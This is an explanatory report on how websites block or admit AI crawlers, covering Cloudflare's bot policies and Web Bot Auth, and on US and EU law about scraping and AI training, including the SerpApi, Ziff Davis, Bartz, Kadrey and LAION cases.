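A forum that requires a login can tie each request to an account instead of guessing who the visitor is. It can count requests per account rather than per IP address, suspend an account that copies too much, and point to the terms its owner accepted on registering. Common Crawl's crawler, CCBot, does not log in, so the forum's new threads would also stay out of Common Crawl. But the forum loses readers who arrive from a search engine looking for one answer, some of whom would have become members. The server also has to enforce the login, since crawlers can read text that is only hidden by a script.

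Many platforms also run an interface for programs, usually called an API, which supplies posts as structured data to anyone with a key. In 2023 X ended free access to its API, which many academics had used. Reddit began charging heavy users of its API the same year, and popular independent apps such as Apollo shut down afterward. Closing an API does little to keep posts out of training data if they remain on open web pages. If the pages are closed as well, an AI developer has to negotiate with the platform or get the posts from someone who already has them.

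### Declared and disguised crawlers

A site can block a declared crawler because the crawler identifies itself. To find a disguised crawler, the site has to rely on indirect signs that some human readers also show. Suppose a forum has 100,000 human visitors and 200 disguised scrapers a day, and its browser check catches 95 percent of the scrapers but wrongly flags 1 percent of the people. It would flag 190 scrapers and 1,000 people, so about five out of six flagged visitors would be human. A stricter check would catch a few more scrapers and annoy many more readers.

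Blocking also gives crawlers a reason not to identify themselves. In August 2025 Cloudflare reported that customers had complained that Perplexity was still crawling their sites after they had blocked it in robots.txt and with firewall rules. Cloudflare ran tests and concluded that Perplexity was also using undeclared crawlers. It removed the company from its list of verified bots and added rules to block the disguised traffic. Perplexity disputed the account. Cloudflare sees requests to a large part of the web, so it could reach a conclusion that a single forum could hardly have reached from its own logs.

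In the United States, whether a scraper breaks the law by getting past a barrier depends partly on Section 1201, the statute on circumventing access controls.

### Web Bot Auth

Web Bot Auth, the IETF project for signing crawler requests, makes a declared identity hard to fake. It works in four steps:

1. The crawler's operator creates a pair of cryptographic keys. It keeps the private key secret and publishes the public key at a standard location on its own domain.
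2. The crawler uses the private key to sign each request and names the operator's domain in a header.
3. The server gets the public key from that domain and checks the signature.
4. If the signature is valid, the site applies whatever rule it has for that operator.

A valid signature shows that the request came from someone who holds the operator's private key. Unlike a list of IP addresses, it still works if the crawler moves to new servers or shares them with other users. The forum could admit OpenAI's search crawler and refuse any program that falsely uses its name. According to Chowdhury, the IETF's working group adopted the proposal as a standards-track document on 1 September 2026. A companion draft describes a card on which an operator can state a bot's identity, purpose and expected crawl rate.

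Signing helps against disguised crawlers only if sites treat unsigned traffic with more suspicion, a step EFF opposes. *Agent-Targeted Cloaking on the Web* (2026) nevertheless describes verifiable identity as the next problem for a web that AI agents use.

### How Cloudflare sets policy for other sites

Many sites rent these barriers from a content-delivery network, a company whose servers stand between a site and its visitors. A few such companies serve much of the web. Gundelach and colleagues looked up the network addresses of the million most popular domains and found that Cloudflare held 40 percent of the addresses they could match to an owner, followed by Amazon with 17 percent. Cloudflare's share is far smaller among the top thousand sites, and the researchers suggest that less popular sites choose it because its free and cheap plans include bot detection by default.

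In July 2024 Cloudflare gave its customers a single button to block AI bots. A year later it began blocking AI crawlers by default. *Towards an Agent-First Web* (2026) calls this the first time a major infrastructure provider had made automated access opt-in for sites. Publishers such as Condé Nast praised the change in Cloudflare's announcement.

Cloudflare has since retreated from blocking by default. On 1 July 2026, it gave customers separate controls for search bots, training bots and agent bots, which fetch pages for a user (Cloudflare, *Your site, your rules*, 2026). It also planned to block training and agent bots from 15 September on pages with ads, for newly added domains. Under that plan, sites that had chosen to block training would also have blocked Googlebot, Applebot and Bingbot, because those crawlers gather pages for both search and training. Cloudflare had changed the plan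 by late August. New customers now start with no blocks unless they tick a box saying that their site earns money from ads, in which case Cloudflare sets training to "Disallow" (Lee, in *Say it once*).

Rijo (2026), in *Cloudflare drops planned Googlebot block for sites refusing AI training*, sets out the four choices that site owners have had for training crawlers since 15 September:

- "Allow" admits them all, unless another rule stops them.
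- "Disallow AI Training" writes a refusal into robots.txt and blocks training-only crawlers, such as those of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Amazon. The Google, Apple and Microsoft search crawlers can still enter.
- "Block on pages with ads" shuts out training crawlers, including those three, wherever Cloudflare detects an ad.
- "Block" shuts them all out of the whole site, so the site also leaves Google Search.

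Cloudflare wrote the conditions for the exemption under "Disallow AI Training". According to Lee, a Cloudflare employee, a company that uses one crawler for search and training must honour a no-training line in robots.txt and let sites opt out of AI summaries. It must also show owners which of their pages it made available for training, and show publicly that refusing training does not hurt a site's ordinary search results. Cloudflare blocks companies that do not meet these conditions.

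Once Googlebot has fetched a page, the site still depends on Google to keep its promises. Microsoft does not expect to read the new robots.txt line until early 2027.

About 17 percent of Cloudflare's sites refuse AI training, and under 1 percent refuse search. In October 2024, Liu and colleagues studied a different group, popular Cloudflare sites whose setting they could determine, and found the AI block switched on at only 5.7 percent. Cloudflare did not publish a list of the crawlers the block covered, so they inferred it by sending test requests to their own site.

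If a site owner pressed the button in 2025 and then forgot about it, the site would have dropped out of Google under the July plan unless the owner objected in time. Under the September rules, Cloudflare instead turned the block into a robots.txt refusal. The owner would have made neither decision. Lawenda calls platform defaults "delegated consent", and the term fits this case too, but Cloudflare's choices also determine which requests get through.

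### Researchers and archives

Barriers against AI crawlers also stop other automated visitors. Gundelach and colleagues visited the 10,000 most popular sites in early 2026 with automated versions of two browsers, Chromium and Firefox, each with and without a visible window. They counted a "soft block" when a server returned an error for forbidden access, too many requests or an unavailable service. Chromium without a visible window was soft-blocked on 15 percent of sites, compared with about 7 percent for the other three set-ups.

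The researchers attributed the blocking to bot detection at 82 percent of the 1,554 sites that blocked at least one set-up. Most of those sites returned a page traceable to a known security company, and the rest blocked only some set-ups. The remaining 18 percent may have been misconfigured, or may have been refusing visitors from Germany or from data centres.

Whether a site blocks automated browsers depends far more on its network provider than on its popularity. About 37 percent of the sites on Cloudflare blocked at least one of the browser set-ups tested, as did 26 percent of those on Akamai, another large network. Among providers that do not switch on bot detection by default, the rate ranged from 0 to 16 percent. The study used ordinary automated browsers running from a German data centre, so its figures reflect what a well-meaning researcher with the usual tools would encounter, not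 how often sites block GPTBot.

The blocks distort research because they are not random. A study of online tracking will undercount whatever is common on sites that use Cloudflare. Gundelach and colleagues cite work in which automated crawls missed up to 45 percent of the sites where real users encountered browser fingerprinting, a way of recognising a device by its settings. Researchers may not know that a site has blocked them. On Akamai, 103 of the 110 blocked sites sent error pages that did not identify a security system. Gundelach and colleagues also reviewed 81 web-measurement papers and found that 83 percent never mentioned blocking. In a separate survey by Liu and colleagues, about 15 percent of sites refused the crawler whatever name it used.

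When sites block archives, the archives lose material they may never be able to collect later. In August 2025 Reddit said it would let the Internet Archive's Wayback Machine archive only Reddit's home page, because AI companies had been taking Reddit posts from the archive's public copies. The archive had not trained a model itself. If a forum with the same policy shut down, its threads would be lost.

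### The load on servers

Site owners reply that they cannot afford to serve every crawler. Crawlers read much faster than people, and Liu and colleagues cite reports that AI crawlers have in effect knocked smaller websites offline. *Towards an Agent-First Web* reports that GPTBot's requests grew by 147 percent in the year to July 2025, and those of Meta's training crawler by 843 percent. Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, said in June 2026 that bot traffic had overtaken human traffic for the first time, according to The Decoder's *Cloudflare replaces its blanket AI bot block with granular controls*. Cloudflare had earlier forecast that this would happen at the end of 2029. The company has a commercial interest in the subject because it sells protection from bots. The Wikimedia Foundation, which has no such interest, made a similar complaint in 2025. Bots accounted for about 35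 percent of page views on its sites, which include Wikipedia, but for 65 percent of the traffic that was most expensive to serve.

Old pages explain much of that gap. People mostly read popular pages, and a content delivery network stores copies of those on servers near them. A crawler that copies everything also requests threads nobody has opened for years, and the forum's own server has to build each of those from its database.

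Server load is a good reason to set rate limits and block crawlers that ignore them, but a weaker reason to refuse crawlers just because they collect training data. A crawler that requests at most one page a second is a small burden for a large forum, though dozens of them could strain a small site. Sites that object only to the load could publish a bulk copy for anyone to download, as Wikipedia does. Blocking Common Crawl may even increase the load if developers who would have used its copy send their own crawlers instead.

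## US law on bypassing barriers and copying for training

A site with no contract with a scraper can try four kinds of claim in the United States: unauthorized access under computer-crime law, interference with its servers, circumvention under Section 1201, and copyright infringement. A forum will probably fail on all four if its threads are public, its servers handled the traffic, robots.txt was its only barrier, and its users own the posts.

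### Computer-crime law

Congress passed the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) in 1986 to deal with hacking. The law makes it a crime to get information by accessing a computer without authorization or by exceeding authorized access, and companies can also sue under it. A site that sues usually has to prove that the defendant accessed its computers without authorization and that this caused at least $5,000 in losses within a year. The losses have to be technical, such as the cost of investigating an intrusion, so missed licence fees generally do not count.

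The Supreme Court narrowed the act in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, looked up a licence plate in a police database in return for money. His job gave him access to the database, but department policy forbade private use. The Court held that he had not broken the act, because people exceed their authorized access only when they enter files, folders or other areas that are off limits to them. It compared the test to a gate that is either up or down. By the same reasoning, a visitor who may read a web page does not break the act by copying it for a forbidden purpose. The Court left open whether a contract or policy can put an area off limits, or only a technical barrier such as a password.

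The hiQ case concerned whether the CFAA bars scraping public web pages. In 2017 LinkedIn sent hiQ, a company that scraped its members' profiles, a cease-and-desist letter and moved to block its requests. hiQ sued to keep its access, and in April 2022 the Ninth Circuit upheld an order that stopped LinkedIn from blocking it while the case continued. The court reasoned that access can be "without authorization" only if a system requires permission, and anyone with a browser could read the profiles. It added that scraping victims might have other claims, such as trespass to chattels. Later that year the trial court found that hiQ had broken LinkedIn's user agreement.

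In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), the Ninth Circuit held that a company violated the CFAA by continuing to collect data from Facebook accounts after Facebook had told it to stop, even with the account holders' permission. A forum in the same circuit would therefore have a much stronger claim over threads that only logged-in members can read than over public ones, provided it had first told the developer in writing to stay out.

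The Ninth Circuit's latest ruling concerns who is accessing a site. The AI company Perplexity makes a browser, Comet, with an assistant that can shop in a user's own Amazon account. Before the release, Amazon told Perplexity that it would not authorize Perplexity's AI products, and Perplexity declined to use a name that would have let Amazon recognize and block the assistant, according to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026). Amazon sued. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) reports that Judge Maxine Chesney relied on *Power Ventures* in granting an injunction in March 2026. The injunction barred Perplexity from using AI agents on Amazon's systems and ordered it to destroy the Amazon data they had obtained.

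The Ninth Circuit vacated that injunction on 4 August 2026. Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) calls it the first ruling by a federal appeals court on AI agents under the CFAA. According to the passages of the opinion in ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *9th Circuit reverses injunction* (2026), Perplexity's assistant takes screenshots of the user's browser, sends them from the user's computer to Perplexity's servers, and receives instructions for navigating the site. The court concluded that the user was accessing Amazon's computers and that Perplexity probably was not. The lawyer Kieran McCarthy had called the March ruling "a shockingly poor effort", and he writes in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (2026) that the appeals court seems to have agreed.

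The ruling is narrow and came early in the case, on a request for a temporary order. The law firm ZwillGen notes that the court did not decide whether Perplexity had authorization or whether Amazon had shown a $5,000 loss, and did not rule out that an agent's developer could be the one accessing a site. The ruling does little to help companies that run training crawlers. GPTBot's requests come from OpenAI's machines without any user asking for them, so OpenAI would be the one accessing a site. Tools such as ChatGPT-User are a harder case because a user requests the page but a company's server usually fetches it.

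### Trespass to chattels

Reddit makes a trespass to chattels claim against Anthropic over Reddit's servers. Such a claim requires harm, unlike trespass on land, which a person commits by walking across a field without permission even if they damage nothing.

Courts used to accept fairly small harms. In *eBay v. Bidder's Edge* (2000), a federal judge in California stopped an auction-comparison site from crawling eBay, although the comparison site's requests made up about 1.5 percent of eBay's traffic. The judge reasoned that if one company could do this, many others would follow, and together they could slow eBay down.

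The California Supreme Court took a stricter view in *Intel v. Hamidi* (2003). Ken Hamidi, a former Intel employee, sent six waves of critical emails to as many as 35,000 staff addresses. Intel lost working time, but its computers worked normally, and the court ruled four to three that this was not enough. The owner must show that the interference damaged the computer system or impaired its use, or threatened to. The majority thought *eBay* was consistent with this rule because many crawlers at once threatened to impair eBay's system.

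The case for counting crawlers together is stronger now than in 2000. If 40 AI crawlers each use 1.5 percent of a forum's server capacity, none of them slows the site alone, but together they use 60 percent of its capacity. A forum that sues one operator has to persuade the court to consider what would happen if the others were free to do the same. It also needs records that show the strain. X's first complaint against Bright Data failed for lack of detail.

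Google could have made a similar argument when it sued SerpApi, which sells scraped search results. Google alleges that SerpApi sends it hundreds of millions of fake queries a day. Novaknown's *Judge Throws Out Google's Scraping Suit Against SerpApi a Second Time* (2026) estimates that this would be 1.5 to 6.5 percent of all Google searches, which is at least the share that eBay complained of. Google sued only under Section 1201, which allows damages of $200 to $2,500 for each act of circumvention and doesn't require proof that a server slowed down. SerpApi, which has revenue of a few million dollars a year, calculated that the minimum damages on Google's own figures would be $7.06 trillion, for about 35 billion acts.

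### Section 1201

Congress passed Section 1201 in 1998, as part of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), mainly to stop people from breaking the encryption on works such as films and software. To win a claim over access, a site has to prove that:

1. Copyright protects a work behind the barrier.
2. The barrier "effectively controls access" to that work. In its ordinary operation, a visitor must have to supply information or go through some process, with the copyright owner's authority, to get in.
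3. The defendant avoided, bypassed or disabled the barrier without the owner's authority.
4. The site suffered an injury.

A separate provision covers anyone who makes or supplies a tool for getting past such barriers. Courts disagree about whether the circumvention must also be connected to copyright infringement. The Ninth Circuit does not require a connection.

#### Robots.txt

Ziff Davis, which publishes CNET and PCMag, argued that OpenAI had broken Section 1201 by crawling its sites despite their robots.txt files. Judge Sidney Stein of the federal court in Manhattan dismissed the claim on 15 December 2025, in a ruling quoted on Barry Sookman's blog. Stein compared robots.txt to a "keep off the grass" sign, which does not control access to a lawn. A crawler can ignore the file and fetch the pages without supplying anything. Stein also held that ignoring the file's request is not circumvention.

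Ziff Davis tried to amend its complaint to allege that reputable bots obey robots.txt by default, and that OpenAI had reconfigured GPTBot to bypass the file after employees found that compliance hindered their work. (GPTBot obeyed robots.txt when Liu and colleagues tested it, though only on two small new sites.) Stein refused the amendment three days after the first ruling. Even if the allegations were true, the file would stop a bot only if its maker chose to obey it.

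The decision gives sites a legal reason to enforce their robots.txt refusals with server blocks, as Cloudflare's customers can, because a crawler would then at least have a barrier to bypass.

#### SearchGuard in two courts

Google launched SearchGuard, an anti-bot system for its search pages, in January 2025. When a query comes from an unfamiliar source, SearchGuard sends the browser a challenge, a script that requests information about the browser and its user. An ordinary browser responds without the user noticing, but most automated programs cannot. SearchGuard blocked SerpApi at first. Google says SerpApi then learned to solve a challenge once and share the resulting pass with machines elsewhere. SerpApi's founder described the method as "creating fake browsers using a multitude of IP addresses".

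Two federal judges ruled within eleven days of each other on whether Section 1201 protects SearchGuard. On 20 July 2026, Chief Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers in California dismissed Google's suit. Google had described its results as publicly available information from across the web, often accompanied by a Knowledge Panel, an information box that "may contain some copyrighted content". PPC Land reports that she permanently dismissed the claims over results that contain nothing copyrighted, because SearchGuard is not protecting a copyrighted work in those cases.

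Where a Knowledge Panel did contain a copyrighted image, Google's claims failed because Gonzalez Rogers could not infer that the owner had let Google control access to it. Google had licences to display such images but had not described their terms. SerpApi lost its other main arguments. She held that Google could sue without owning the copyright, that disguising queries and sharing solved challenges could count as circumvention, and that a company can break the rule on circumvention tools without selling them.

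On 31 July Judge Paul Engelmayer, in Manhattan, let Reddit proceed with most of its Section 1201 case against SerpApi and Perplexity. Reddit alleged that SerpApi's tool got past SearchGuard and that Perplexity used the tool to collect Reddit posts from Google's results to use in its answers. According to Reddit's *Complaint* (2025), Perplexity's citations of Reddit increased forty-fold after Reddit told it to stop.

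SerpApi argued that SearchGuard could not control access to text that anyone could read on Google. According to Loeb & Loeb, Engelmayer rejected this because SearchGuard distinguishes between visitors, and compared it to a door with facial recognition that opens only for a house's residents. Engelmayer also thought it plausible that some of the excerpts were creative enough for copyright. The rule that denies protection to short phrases covers names and slogans, not excerpts of several sentences.

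Engelmayer's ruling also means that an AI developer cannot necessarily avoid a Section 1201 claim by hiring another company to get past a barrier. Perplexity could be directly liable because, according to Reddit, it set the parameters and ran the queries itself.

Engelmayer dismissed one Section 1201 claim because it relied on a rule about measures that prevent copying, and SearchGuard does not control what people do with a page once they have it.

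#### Why the results differed

Reddit won in July where Google had lost mainly because Reddit gave details about permission. Reddit's users own their posts, but its user agreement gives it rights to distribute and protect them. According to Reddit's *Plaintiff's Consolidated Response in Opposition* (2026), the company requires licensees such as Google to guard against unauthorized access and scraping. Users therefore gave permission to Reddit, which gave it to Google. Engelmayer held that the owner needed to authorize only access controls in general, not SearchGuard in particular. Ars Technica, quoted in Pixel Envy's *SerpApi’s Motion to Dismiss Reddit Lawsuit Fails*, summarised the reasoning: it would be impractical to rewrite a licence whenever a company changed its security.

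Reddit sued over its users' posts and tens of thousands of its own, while Google sued over whole pages of search results, many of which contained no copyrighted work.

Google tried to fill the gap in its amended complaint of 10 August, which listed four sources of permission: its Reddit licence, agreements with two unnamed content providers, and its own privacy policy, which promises to protect users' uploads from unauthorized access. PPC Land's *SerpApi faces revived Google scraping claims built on Reddit licensing terms* reports that the Reddit licence directs Google not to let third parties extract the content and exploit it commercially. Google also quoted a statement from Reddit's own lawsuit that it "has always authorized" its partners to prevent unauthorized access. SerpApi (2026) moved to dismiss again two weeks later, arguing that Google had not shown the owners' authority by relying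 on licences it had not filed with the court.

Gonzalez Rogers agreed with SerpApi on 9 November and rejected all four sources. She called the allegations about one unnamed partner "bare and conclusory" and, according to Novaknown, held that the Reddit licence did not show that copyright owners had authorized SearchGuard. But she accepted that permission does not require a written contract. Schwartz (2026) notes in *Google Loses Another Round in Legal Battle Against SerpApi Over Search Scraping* that she did not rule that SerpApi's scraping was lawful. She kept the exchange of evidence on hold and gave Google until 30 November to amend its complaint again, after which she would dismiss the case for good.

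| | Ziff Davis v. OpenAI | Google v. SerpApi | Reddit v. SerpApi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Court | Manhattan, December 2025 | Northern California, July and November 2026 | Manhattan, July 2026 |
| Barrier | robots.txt | SearchGuard | SearchGuard |
| Work behind it | Articles | Mostly links and facts, sometimes a licensed image | Posts by Reddit and its users |
| Owner's authority | Not in dispute | Not shown | Plausible, from user agreement and licence |
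| Result | Dismissed | Dismissed twice | Most Section 1201 claims proceed |

In July the two SearchGuard rulings were easy to reconcile, and Engelmayer wrote that the Google decision was "not to the contrary". They have been harder to reconcile since November. By then Google had described terms of its Reddit licence in its complaint, but Gonzalez Rogers still found no authority from the owners. The difference may still come partly from what each company put in its complaint, as Reddit could rely on its agreement with the users who wrote the posts. But the judges also seem to differ on how specific an owner's permission has to be. Neither ruling binds other courts, and appeals would go to different circuits.

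internetcases' *Reddit DMCA anticircumvention decision strengthens the value of structured data licensing* concludes that companies should document who may use their data and who may protect it. For the forum with the washing-machine post, this could mean a sentence in its terms in which users authorize it to keep automated programs away from their posts. The forum would then run its own browser check under its own agreement with the author, so it would not need to show that a search engine had permission too. It would still have trouble with a post that was only a part number and a price.

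### Copyright infringement and fair use

A Section 1201 claim concerns how someone gained access to a work, while an infringement claim concerns the copying itself. Troutman Pepper Locke (2025) notes that Reddit's lawsuit bears little resemblance to the usual dispute over AI and fair use. Developers copy works when they collect and train on them, so the main dispute in infringement cases is whether fair use excuses the copying. Courts weigh four factors: the purpose of the use, the nature of the work, how much the defendant took, and the effect on the market for the work.

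Two federal judges in San Francisco ruled on copying for AI training in the same week of June 2025. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, three authors sued over books that Anthropic had used to train Claude. Judge Alsup, who had also decided X's case against Bright Data, considered each kind of copying separately. He held that training was fair use because it was highly transformative, meaning that it used the books for a very different purpose. He held that scanning print books Anthropic had bought was also fair use, since each scan replaced a paper copy. But Anthropic had also downloaded more than seven million pirated books to build a permanent library, and Alsup held that a later fair use did not excuse the downloading.

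Anthropic settled the claims over pirated books in September 2025 for $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each of roughly 500,000 books. It paid because of how it had acquired the books, since Alsup had already found the training lawful. The settlement also meant that no appeals court would review that ruling.

In *Kadrey v. Meta*, Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta against thirteen authors, although Meta too had downloaded pirated books. He considered the downloads together with their purpose, which was to train Meta's Llama models. Meta won because the authors had offered no real evidence of harm to their market. Chhabria stressed that the ruling covered only those authors, and he thought training without permission would often be unlawful because a model can flood the market with competing works. Alsup had dismissed that concern, comparing it to a complaint that schools teach children to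 write well.

The judges agreed that losing fees for AI training does not count as market harm, which matters to sites hoping to sell their data. A publisher would need other evidence of harm, such as readers turning to a chatbot instead of its articles.

Neither case involved web pages. A page that a server sends to anyone who requests it is not a pirated copy, so the part of *Bartz* that Anthropic lost may not apply to ordinary crawling. A developer that got articles by breaking through a paywall would be in a weaker position. In a May 2025 report, the US Copyright Office said that knowingly training on pirated or illegally accessed works should weigh against fair use but not decide the question. If courts adopt that view, a site's barrier could help it in an infringement case as well as under Section 1201. This would help a newspaper more than a forum, because a forum usually cannot sue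 over its users' copyrights.

Appeals have moved slowly. After Chhabria's ruling, the plaintiffs still had a claim that Meta had distributed pirated books while downloading them, which postponed an appeal on training. An earlier case, *Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence*, reached an appeals court first. The trial judge rejected fair use for a legal search tool that had trained on a competitor's editorial notes, and the Third Circuit agreed in 2025 to hear an early appeal. Ross's tool did not generate text, so even a ruling against Ross would leave room to argue that chatbots are different.

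### The open-web objection

Critics of the SerpApi lawsuits say that platforms are using copyright law to restrict access to public pages they did not write. SerpApi points out in *Reddit's Lawsuit Is a Dangerous Attempt to Expand Platform Power* that Reddit's users, not Reddit, own the posts. SerpApi has an obvious interest, but the Ninth Circuit raised a similar concern in the hiQ case, warning that letting companies decide who may collect public data they do not own could create "information monopolies".

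Google's position as plaintiff is awkward because it built its search engine by copying other people's sites. To succeed, it has to show that its results pages contain many copyrighted works belonging to others. Meredith Rose of Public Knowledge told Ars Technica that Google's lawyers had talked themselves into "a little bit of a corner". Google also offers few ways to buy what SerpApi sells. Novaknown reports that Google's Custom Search interface is closed to new customers and will shut on 1 January 2027, and that only approved partners can use Google's interface for searching the whole web.

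Google's general counsel, DeLaine Prado (2025), replied in *Why we’re taking legal action against SerpApi’s unlawful scraping* that the scraping overrides websites' and rightsholders' choices about who should have access to their content. In its amended complaint, Google added that it follows sites' crawling instructions and SerpApi does not. Reddit's chief legal officer, Ben Lee, described an "industrial-scale 'data laundering' economy" in Bloomberg Government's *Reddit Sues Perplexity, Others Over Alleged Data Scraping*. Reddit also argues, as it does against Anthropic, that scraping threatens privacy because scrapers can keep posts that users have deleted. Engelmayer gave this argument particular weight in finding that Reddit had suffered an injury, because the ability to delete posts lets people talk candidly about subjects such as addiction.

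The privacy argument is the strongest of these, and it supports Reddit much better than it supports Google. Google's claim that it respects sites' choices is weaker, because a site can't refuse Googlebot without giving up its place in Google Search. Still, a win for SerpApi would also hurt small sites. Pixel Envy's *Judge Dismisses Google's Lawsuit Against SerpApi* opposes strengthening Google's monopoly but raises the concern that the ruling takes away some of the little control site owners have over scraping.

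Gonzalez Rogers's July ruling addresses part of the objection, since under it Section 1201 does not protect pages that contain only links and facts. But a scraper cannot tell whether a page includes a copyrighted image until it has loaded the page. If Engelmayer's approach prevails, a researcher who collects posts from behind a browser check could face the same claim as Perplexity. The Librarian of Congress can grant exemptions from Section 1201 every three years, and academics have had one for text and data mining since 2021. It covers digital books and films that their institutions have lawfully acquired, so it does not help someone who wants to study current forum posts.

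## The European opt-out from text and data mining

In the European Union, a robots.txt file can determine whether a developer's copying is lawful, whereas a US judge compared the file to a "keep off the grass" sign. EU copyright law has no general exception like fair use, so copying a protected work infringes copyright unless a specific exception covers it. Commercial AI developers rely on the exception for text and data mining, which does not apply to works whose rightholders have opted out.

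The exception comes from the 2019 Directive on Copyright in the Digital Single Market, which member states had to put into national law by June 2021. The directive defines text and data mining as any automated technique that analyses digital text and data to produce information, such as patterns, trends and correlations. The definition predates ChatGPT, but courts have consistently treated AI training as a form of mining, according to Open Future's *LAION Round 2* (2025).

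### Articles 3 and 4

The directive has one mining exception for research and another for everyone.

| | Article 3 | Article 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Who may mine | Research organisations, and cultural institutions such as libraries and museums | Anyone, including companies |
| Purpose | Scientific research | Any |
| Access to the work | Must be lawful | Must be lawful |
| Whether a rightholder can refuse | No | Yes |
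| How long copies may be kept | As long as research requires, including checking results | As long as mining requires |

Article 4 requires a refusal, which lawyers call a reservation of rights, to be express. If the work is publicly available online, the rightholder must also make the refusal "in an appropriate manner, such as machine-readable means". A recital, one of the explanatory notes that precede the directive's articles, lists a website's terms and conditions among those means. Most of the litigation has been about whether ordinary terms written for people are enough.

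To enforce a reservation under Article 4, a site only has to show that it reserved its rights in the required form, whereas a contract claim requires proof that the crawler's operator accepted the site's terms. A site can also forbid commercial mining by contract, because the directive protects only the research exception in Article 3 from contrary terms. Under that exception, a site may limit requests to protect its servers, but it cannot forbid the mining itself.

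The forum with the washing-machine post could reserve its own database right, since Article 4 is an exception to database rights as well as copyright, though the copyright in the post belongs to the user who wrote it. In the Hamburg case described below, the appeal court accepted that a stock photo agency's reservation could in principle benefit the photographer, according to Grünecker's *AI and Copyright*. The forum might be able to opt out on its users' behalf in the same way. But the photographer had commissioned the agency to exploit the picture, which is a closer relationship than most people have with a forum.

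### What counts as machine-readable

Robert Kneschke, a German photographer, sued LAION, a non-profit association that publishes datasets for AI research. In 2021 LAION had downloaded one of his pictures from a photo agency's website while building LAION-5B, a set of 5.85 billion pairs of images and descriptions. LAION used a trained model to check that each description matched its image. The agency's terms, written in ordinary English, prohibited automated programs on the site.

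The Hamburg Regional Court dismissed the claim on 27 September 2024 because the research exception covered LAION. According to the court's headnotes, creating a dataset to give away free is non-commercial even if companies later use it (translation published with Pesch, 2025, *The case of LAION*). The court also said, without needing to decide the point, that the agency's terms were probably machine-readable, since language models can interpret ordinary text.

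The Hamburg Higher Regional Court dismissed Kneschke's appeal on 10 December 2025 but disagreed with the lower court about the terms. According to Open Future, the judges held that software must be able to interpret a refusal well enough to exclude the work automatically. They applied this test to the technology of late 2021, when crawlers could not reliably interpret a page of legal English. They also noted that the clause never mentioned text and data mining, so a program would have had to work out whether the ban covered it. LAION therefore won under both Article 3 and Article 4.

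The judges did not decide whether the same terms would be valid today. Reading every site's terms with a language model is now cheap. Common Crawl's November 2026 archive covers 41.2 million hosts. If each had a 5,000-token terms page, reading them all would take 206 billion tokens and cost about $20,600 at ten cents per million. Accuracy would be a bigger problem. A 1 percent error rate would misclassify 412,000 hosts, and LAION had argued that a refusal should count only if software can find and classify it without risk of error. But a court that required error-free classification would rule out almost every refusal written in prose, and robots.txt parsers make mistakes too.

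Courts elsewhere have reached different answers on how an opt-out must be expressed. In *DPG Media v. HowardsHome* (October 2024), Dutch publishers sued a media-monitoring company that had scraped their news sites. The Amsterdam District Court held that an opt-out need not follow a single technical standard, but automated systems must be able to detect and process it. The publishers had named only a few AI crawlers in robots.txt, and the court held that this did not opt them out of mining by HowardsHome, whose crawler was not listed. A year later, Denmark's Maritime and Commercial Court accepted a scraping ban stated on an ordinary web page of policies. The law firm Garrigues identifies that case as *BoligPortal v. ReData* and warns that an opt-out cannot work across the EU if its validity depends on the country.

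| Ruling | How the site refused | Whether the refusal was valid |
|---|---|---|
| Hamburg Regional Court, September 2024 | Terms in plain English | Probably, but the case turned on Article 3 |
| Amsterdam District Court, October 2024 | A few AI crawlers named in robots.txt | Not against an unnamed crawler |
| Danish Maritime and Commercial Court, October 2025 | A scraping ban on a public policy page | Yes |
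| Hamburg Higher Regional Court, December 2025 | The same English terms | No, for copying in 2021 |

None of the four cases concerned model training, though LAION-5B has been used for that. heise online's *AI Training* reports that the Hamburg appeal court allowed a further appeal because the questions were important. The case is now before Germany's Federal Court of Justice, according to Hogan Lovells' *Robert Kneschke v. LAION e.V. (Higher Regional Court Hamburg)*. That court could uphold the result on the research exception alone, without deciding what "machine-readable" means.

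### A ban in the terms and an open robots.txt

Suppose a regional newspaper publishes free articles online. Its terms say that nobody may use them for text and data mining or to train AI, but its robots.txt file lets every crawler in. Cui and colleagues found 18 popular sites with a similar mismatch. An AI company copies the articles, and the newspaper sues in an EU country. A court would have to answer five questions:

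1. Did the company copy protected works in the EU? Articles normally qualify, so this depends on where the company made the copies.
2. Did it have lawful access? The articles are free to read, so it did. If it had bypassed a paywall, Article 4 would not help it, whatever robots.txt allowed.
3. Who made the copies, and why? A university studying news coverage could rely on Article 3, and the newspaper's ban would have no effect on it. A company training a commercial chatbot needs Article 4.
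4. Did the newspaper expressly refuse? It did, because the clause names mining and training. A general ban on "automated programs" would be weaker after the Hamburg appeal.
5. Was the refusal machine-readable when the company made its copies? Under the Hamburg ruling, it was not in 2021. For copies made in 2026, the newspaper could argue that a crawler's operator can now have software read the terms.

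The company would reply that the newspaper's robots.txt file was itself a machine-readable answer giving permission. The newspaper could answer that the file controls only crawling, not use, which is how Google itself described robots.txt in October 2026. The newspaper has the better reading of the standard, but a judge may hesitate to hold a company liable for following the one file that crawlers are known to read. The newspaper could avoid the argument by refusing training in robots.txt as well.

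### Like Company v. Google

The EU's Court of Justice, which has the final say on what the directive means, received its first case on generative AI from a Hungarian court. The claimant, Like Company, runs local news sites and accuses Google of using its articles to train Gemini and of reproducing them in Gemini's answers between June 2023 and May 2024. Its claim rests on the separate right that the directive gives press publishers over the online use of their publications, not on copyright in the articles.

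Advocate General Szpunar, who advises the Court, delivered an opinion on 3 November 2026. In *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (2026), he described the training questions as hypothetical. The CJEU's press release, *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026), gives two reasons: nothing showed that Google had trained on Like Company's articles, and training is not an "online use" of them. Szpunar addressed training anyway and concluded that the mining exception generally permits it. He warned that some of his views on the hypothetical questions are provisional.

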